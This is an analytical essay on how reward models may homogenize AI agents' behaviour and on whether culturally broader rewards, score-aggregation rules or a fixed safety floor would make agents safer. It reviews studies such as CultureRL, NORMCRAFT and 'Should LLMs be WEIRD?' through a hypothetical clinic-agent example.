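This is good evidence against treating every similarity in wording as a similarity in thought. But in contests where more of the code appeared to be AI-written, the approaches were also slightly more alike, with an increase about half as large as the one for wording. The result also may not apply to most emails and appointments, because Kaggle rewards competitors for finding something their rivals have missed and they offer no such reward.

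Burtch suggests that people keep control of the choices they specify and get the model's defaults for the rest. If so, the study is less reassuring about agents than it first appears. A client who asks an agent to book a room probably specifies the date and price, but not the tone of the message or how to treat the receptionist. The norms built into the reward can then determine how the agent handles both.

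### Whether homogenization belongs in AI safety

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety should treat the loss of diversity as a central concern. Rare cases often decide whether a system is safe, as with driverless cars, so a model that drops them will handle unusual situations badly. People who see too little variety may also find it harder to imagine alternatives and gradually lose influence over their own culture. The paper warns that harms that look merely social can escalate, citing social networks, which have in some cases contributed to violence and even genocide.

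The argument about rare cases fits the clinic examples well, since an unfamiliar custom or idiom can determine whether someone gets hurt. The comparison with social networks is weaker. The paper blames them partly for echo chambers and polarization, in which groups grow further apart. This shows how much harm a widely used technology can do, but not that making people more alike would cause such harm.

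An older objection to the idea of a slow loss of influence is that newspapers, radio and television also carried a few producers' tastes and ideals into millions of homes, and societies went on arguing and changing their minds. Qiu, He and colleagues acknowledge that influence is not necessarily harmful or irreversible, and that reviews of research on recommendation systems still disagree about whether these systems create echo chambers. AI models are also easy to replace. A developer who discovers a mistake in a shared reward can correct it once and retrain every agent that used it.

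That is a strong reply to the claim that today's influence is already permanent. It is less convincing about the future, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it. Developers who rely on users' ratings could mistake a preference that their own agents encouraged for one that users already had. Agents also carry out tasks, so a person may be affected by a choice they never saw, whereas a television viewer at least sees the programme.

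The evidence on how long AI's influence lasts is inconclusive. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent for at least two months. That is longer than the effects of most advertisements last, but far short of lock-in. The experiment also shows that an AI can weaken entrenched beliefs.

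### What is known about rewards in particular

Most of these studies examined chat output, users' messages or finished code and did not isolate the effect of a reward. Comparisons between stages of training come closer to doing so. Sourati and colleagues cite evidence from Kirk and colleagues (2023) that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually relies on a reward model, reduces variety in style and expression. Rios-Sialer cites research in which models had less conceptual diversity after alignment training than before it, but also cites work that traces the loss to the data used after pretraining, so the reward may be only part of the cause.

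These comparisons concern the variety within one model's answers, but the loop requires different agents to become more alike. An agent can give nearly the same answer every time and still differ sharply from its competitors.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with CARB showed that different rewards can make copies of one language model behave differently. To test for a monoculture, researchers would instead need to train several different language models on one reward. Based on the arithmetic, the models' behaviour should converge where the reward clearly favours some responses over others and training allows that difference to affect behaviour. It should converge less elsewhere, as the case of Starling and its country rankings suggests.

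## Whether broader rewards make agents safer

If a narrow reward makes agents dangerous, a broader one should make them safer. Developers can broaden a reward by telling the scorer more about the place where the agent works, which helps only if the scorer uses that information to protect people. They can also let more communities contribute to the score, but this works only with a sensible rule for cases where those communities disagree.

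### Telling the model about local norms

The easiest method is to name the country in the prompt, so that the model adjusts its answer or score based on what it associates with that country. The gains are small. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, naming the country clearly helped only one of three models, and Elle found that describing a group to a reward model usually made the model match that group less well.

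A developer can also put a country's survey answers in the prompt, but this can make the model worse at recognizing harm. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind on a small Qwen model for nine countries. On average, the match between the model's answers and the World Values Survey rose from 72.5 to 75.1 out of 100. But the model's score for detecting hate speech and other abuse fell in all nine countries, from an average of 41.2 to 31.6. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the survey statements fitted the culture but conflicted with the safety aims of the detection task.

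Their own method, CultureRL, uses the survey as a source of rewards. They began with questions whose most common answer differs between countries, and kept 62 that GPT-4o judged to concern central cultural themes such as gender roles and family duties. They turned each country's most common answer into a statement, for example that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, and sorted the statements into eight topics.

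In training, the Qwen model answers a question, and a program finds the closest topic. GPT-4o-mini then compares the answer with the country's statements on that topic. The reward is +1 if the answer supports at least one statement, −1 if it contradicts any of them, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. After training, the model no longer needs the norms in its prompt. Training one model on all nine countries raised its average abuse-detection score to 48.2, although its score for Bangladesh fell slightly.

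The reward takes the most common answer as the country's answer, so a view held by 51 percent of people counts as much as one held by 99 percent. The scorer also makes mistakes. In a check of 101 answers against Chinese norms, GPT-4o-mini's rewards matched human labels 81 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, changed the judge model instead. With their method, Think-as-Locals, the judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes out the criteria that matter in the relevant culture, and then picks an answer. During training it gets +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, plus a further reward if its criteria raise the probability it assigns to the right choice. The developer gets both a verdict and reasons that a local person could check.

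*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write down the norms that apply to a situation. A second model, which needs no further training, then answers with those norms in its prompt. For example, when someone asks for advice about sunscreen, the answer may also suggest suitable clothing.

The generator learned from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. For more than half of the norms, Claude wrote one situation where a person is about to act, one where they have followed the norm and one where they have broken it. The generator had to name the same norm for all three, so it couldn't treat whatever people do as the norm. The group did not use the norms as a reward, but a developer could give them to a scorer as a rubric.

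Each method improved results, but in each case a simpler alternative did nearly as well or better:

| Method | What the researchers measured | Before | After | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureRL, one model for nine countries | Match with survey answers | 72.5 | 82.8 | 79.5, by imitating example answers |
| Think-as-Locals, 7-billion-parameter judge | Correct choices on CARB in three languages | 62.6% | 78.8% | 75.5%, with an existing method retrained on the same data |
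| NORMCRAFT | Answers that reflect a relevant norm, as graded by people | 51% | 73% | 75%, with an untrained generator shown three examples |

The last row covers only 50 situations, so the difference between 73 and 75 percent means little. When a judge model graded all 483, the trained generator scored slightly higher, at 76.8 percent to 74.1. Much of the benefit seems to come from having relevant cultural material at all, and less from the particular training method.

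These three groups measured survey answers, choices between texts, and advice. None of them tested an agent that makes bookings, purchases or phone calls. In the CASA tests, GPT-4o often mentioned a cultural problem in chat but seldom did so as a web agent, so improvements in a model's text answers may not carry over to its actions.

These methods also supply mostly opinions and customs, but the clinic's scorer lacked a fact, that a phone call could get a woman beaten. A statement that people in the town strongly disapprove of sex before marriage could protect the patient by lowering the score for calling her family, on the grounds that the call is dangerous, or it could raise the score, on the grounds that the family deserves to know.

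### Whether a scorer can use what it is told

A scorer may fail to find the relevant information about a user even when the user's profile contains it. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built 288 artificial users by combining 18 sets of values, taken from real survey respondents, with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for warm or concise answers. Six scorers, four judge models and two reward models, read a user's profile and picked which of two answers the user would prefer.

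Given the full profile of about 200 statements about values, the best scorer was right about 75 percent of the time. Given only the relevant statements, it was right over 99 percent of the time. The second figure is high partly because the test included only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly from the relevant statements alone. Still, the drop shows that a scorer can fail to use a statement when it is one of 200, even if it uses the same statement correctly without the irrelevant ones. A scorer given a long file about the clinic's town could fail in the same way. A generator like NORMCRAFT's, which lists only the norms for the case at hand, might help.

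Without a profile, the scorers favoured secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance or expressed little national pride. In some cases, a profile's values favoured one answer and its style preferences favoured the other. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the scorers followed style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favoured style when the profile listed as many statements about values as about style.

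An agent trained with such a scorer might learn to use the right tone even when its actions are wrong. The conversations were in English and GPT-4o wrote all the answers, which limits what the test can show about users elsewhere. Ghate and colleagues consider their controlled setting easier than real use.

### Combining the scores of several communities

Now suppose that every community has an accurate scorer of its own, and one agent has to choose an action that affects all of them. It can do P, Q or nothing:

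| Community | P | Q | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the average, the agent picks P, although C would rather it did nothing. Including C in the reward does not change the choice. A weighted average would favor Q only if C had more than four ninths of the weight. Under the worst-off rule, the agent picks the action with the highest minimum score, which is Q.

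If we add community D, which scores P at 0.9, Q at −0.1 and doing nothing at 0.1, P still has the highest average, at 0.675. But the lowest scores are now 0.0 for P, −0.1 for Q and 0.1 for doing nothing, so the worst-off rule selects doing nothing. Compared with Q, that lowers the scores of A, B and C by 0.4 each and raises D's by 0.2.

Adding a community can lower an action's minimum score but can never raise it. As long as nobody objects much to doing nothing, a worst-off reward therefore tends to make the agent more passive as more communities are included. Passivity can be unsafe if, for example, P is a campaign of vaccination reminders and doing nothing could lead to deaths. The rule also depends on 0.0 meaning the same thing in every community, but C's raters may simply score more harshly.

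Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice. If its actions in each community affect only that community, it can do P in A, B and D and do Q in C, and every community gets the action it prefers. Local rewards work best in this situation. The approach fails when an action affects more than one community, as when a patient's family belongs to one community and she has joined another.

A compromise is to exclude any action that some community scores below a fixed limit, then choose the remaining action with the highest average score. With all four communities and a limit of −0.05, the agent does P, the most popular action, but with a limit of 0.05 it does nothing. Whoever sets the limit has a great deal of power, because a small change in it can stop the agent from acting.

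### Whether breadth conflicts with human rights

Some people worry that a reward that reflects more of humanity will also reflect more of its prejudices. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested five models on the World Values Survey, measuring how closely each model's answers matched those of WEIRD countries and how often they conflicted with human rights. It reports that models less aligned with WEIRD values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more varied answers but were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated human rights.

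The full results are less clear. Each figure below is the percentage of a model's answers that violated at least one article of a charter:

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| ASEAN declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
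| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

BLOOM and Qwen both show a gap of 2 to 4 points only when compared with GPT-4, and only under the Universal Declaration and the African charter. GPT-3.5, which the paper calls the most WEIRD model, did about as well as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 had the lowest rate throughout, but it differs from the others in more than cultural leanings, and its safety training might explain its lead.

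The regional charters matter because a critic could dismiss the Universal Declaration as Western. According to Zhou and colleagues, the ASEAN and Arab documents put more emphasis on state sovereignty and local values, and the African charter prioritizes collective rights, but the charters are similar in their fundamentals. They also describe the pattern of violations as consistent. GPT-4's lead is consistent, but the order of the other four models changes from charter to charter, so the regional results weaken the claim that WEIRD models respect rights more.

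#### How the study identified violations

Three judge models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, decided by majority vote whether an answer violated an article. Each also graded its own answers. Two of the researchers checked the verdicts by classifying 150 answers under the Universal Declaration by hand, consulting an expert when they disagreed. The judges were right 91 percent of the time, but if about 14 percent of the sampled answers were violations, as the overall results suggest, a judge that never reported a violation would have been right 86 percent of the time. The researchers did not check the regional verdicts this way.

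Some answers were counted as violations even though they didn't endorse anything. The survey asks how often election officials or others prevent opposition candidates from running in the respondent's country. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", which is true in some countries, but the judges counted the answer as a violation of political rights.

#### Whether the result concerns safety

The models only answered a survey, but some of their answers could matter in an agent's reward. One item says that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. A scorer that agreed might not penalize a clinic's agent for telling a patient's husband about her visit. But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, and BLOOM, the least, were both among those that agreed, so this danger does not come only from breadth.

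CultureRL shows more directly how a broader reward could do harm. Zhou and colleagues report that only 23 percent of survey respondents in Tajikistan said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, while the majority chose an answer between "never" and "always". Tajikistan was not one of CultureRL's nine countries. But if a developer applied the method there and kept this question, an answer that beating is never justified would lose a point because it contradicts the country's statement. Representing the population more accurately would therefore make the reward less protective of women.

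### Uniform behaviour and local behaviour

People who work on safety usually want an agent to behave the same way everywhere, because they can then learn something about its behavior in other places from a test in one. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a fault when a reward model scores an answer differently after translation. They are plainly right in the case of the cancelled insulin prescription. Local variation also means more versions to test, and dishonest users can exploit it by claiming to live wherever their request is normal.

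People who work on fairness often want agents to behave differently in different places, because an agent that behaves identically everywhere usually follows the manners of whoever trained it. Uniformity is also a safety risk, because when every agent shares a scorer, the scorer's errors occur everywhere at once.

Much of this conflict disappears if the agent has the same concern for harm everywhere but adapts its conduct to the place. Protecting a patient from violence may require texting in one town and phoning in another. An agent that phones in both is consistent in its actions but not in how well it protects patients. Developers can test for consistent protection by comparing how much danger people face in each place, instead of comparing the agent's actions.

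The conflict remains where people disagree about what counts as harm. Kazeev and Phan give examples in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026). About 30 percent of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and more than 130 jurisdictions allow it at home. Consensual sex between people of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries. An agent that gives advice on parenting or relationships can follow the local majority or override it, and Kazeev and Phan see no neutral option.

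### Who would set a safety floor

One response to such disagreements is a safety floor, a small set of prohibitions that stay fixed everywhere while other behaviour adapts to local norms. Kazeev and Phan propose a floor made up of goals for the AI's conduct instead of prohibitions. In their proposal, the AI should be as competent as possible while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. It can't break these limits to get better results, but it can always refuse a request.

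Above this floor, they allow two kinds of variation. An AI can adapt its language, formality and assumptions, such as which country's contract law applies. It can also adapt its recommendations where reasonable values differ, such as how much weight to give family against career. But it must not treat a bribe as acceptable just because bribes are common locally.

This floor does surprisingly little to prevent the clinic's phone call to the patient's family. The call is accurate and honest, and it may be legal where privacy law is weak. Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's goal, and the call serves the clinic's goal of getting patients back. They could reply that an agent is incompetent if it ignores what a call means in that town, since they say the same of career advice that ignores a user's culture. They also say that separate safety rules against lawful but harmful outputs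 would remain, but then those rules would protect the patient rather than this floor, and someone would still have to write them.

Kazeev and Phan anticipate the objection that their floor is the product of one culture. They admit that they write from within a tradition, but argue that each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on what people prefer. Accuracy can be checked against the facts, competence against outcomes, and an AI's honesty against its own internal probabilities. The test for lawfulness is whether officials apply rules predictably and to everyone. Kazeev and Phan say that gender roles have no such test, so an AI can learn about them only by adding up opinions.

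The reply is strongest for accuracy, because whether a vaccine works doesn't depend on a vote. It is weaker for competence, because someone has to decide which outcomes count. Kazeev and Phan accept this when they say that educational advice could be judged by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion. An AI could also give accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to make a child obey by hitting him. To rule that out, a developer has to decide that the child's welfare matters more than the parent's goal. Most people may agree with that decision, but it isn't among the floor's four parts.

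Lawfulness requires the most interpretation. Two men in a country that criminalizes their relationship might ask an agent to book a room discreetly. Kazeev and Phan don't want AI to help people evade "legitimate adjudication", but they also object to AI that suppresses same-sex couples. They say the rule of law doesn't mean obeying every statute. Someone then has to decide which statutes the agent may help people avoid, and a government is unlikely to leave that decision to a foreign company.

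Their rules for censorship are more specific. If a law requires an AI to leave something out, the AI should omit as little as the law allows and disclose the omission. If a law requires the AI to state a falsehood, it should refuse to discuss the subject. If refusing is also illegal, no answer meets the floor, and the developer must obey or leave the country.

The floor's strictness also varies by place. Kazeev and Phan concede that customers would abandon an assistant with perfect integrity. They would therefore set the assistant's standards above those of the surrounding society but below perfect integrity. It would be allowed to write a persuasive sales pitch but not to invent a testimonial. This is practical, but it requires a developer to judge how honest each society is before deciding how honest the AI should be.

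None of this makes a floor worse than the alternatives, because someone chooses the values in every reward. Kazeev and Phan point out that an AI aligned with "human preferences" in practice follows the preferences of whichever raters the developer's budget covered. A published floor at least lets people see what they are objecting to. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version with its reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They say this needs no new institution, because benchmarks, auditors and safety institutes already do much of this work. But countries without technical staff have little influence over those bodies, so the people most likely to find the floor foreign would have the least say in revising it.

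#### A floor still needs local knowledge

A fixed list of prohibitions would be easier to agree on, but an agent would still have to recognize when an action breaks one. Suppose the clinic's agent may never take an action with an estimated harm above 0.5. The phone call's harm to the community is 0.6, so the limit should block it. But the scorer from elsewhere estimates the harm at 0.05, so the call is allowed. That estimate would have to move 82 percent of the way towards the community's before the limit blocked the call. When harm only counted against the reward, moving 18 percent of the way was enough to make the agent send a text instead. Lowering the limit to 0.2 would reduce the required shift to 27 percent, but it would also ban more actions that are worth their risks.

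A floor therefore can't replace better local information, but it can narrow what developers need to ask. People who disagree about sex before marriage can still agree on whether a phone call is likely to get a woman beaten, because that is a question of fact. A developer could fix a short list of injuries that count everywhere and ask people in each place what tends to cause them. Someone would still have to decide whom to believe, because the patient and her father may give very different accounts of what happens after the call.
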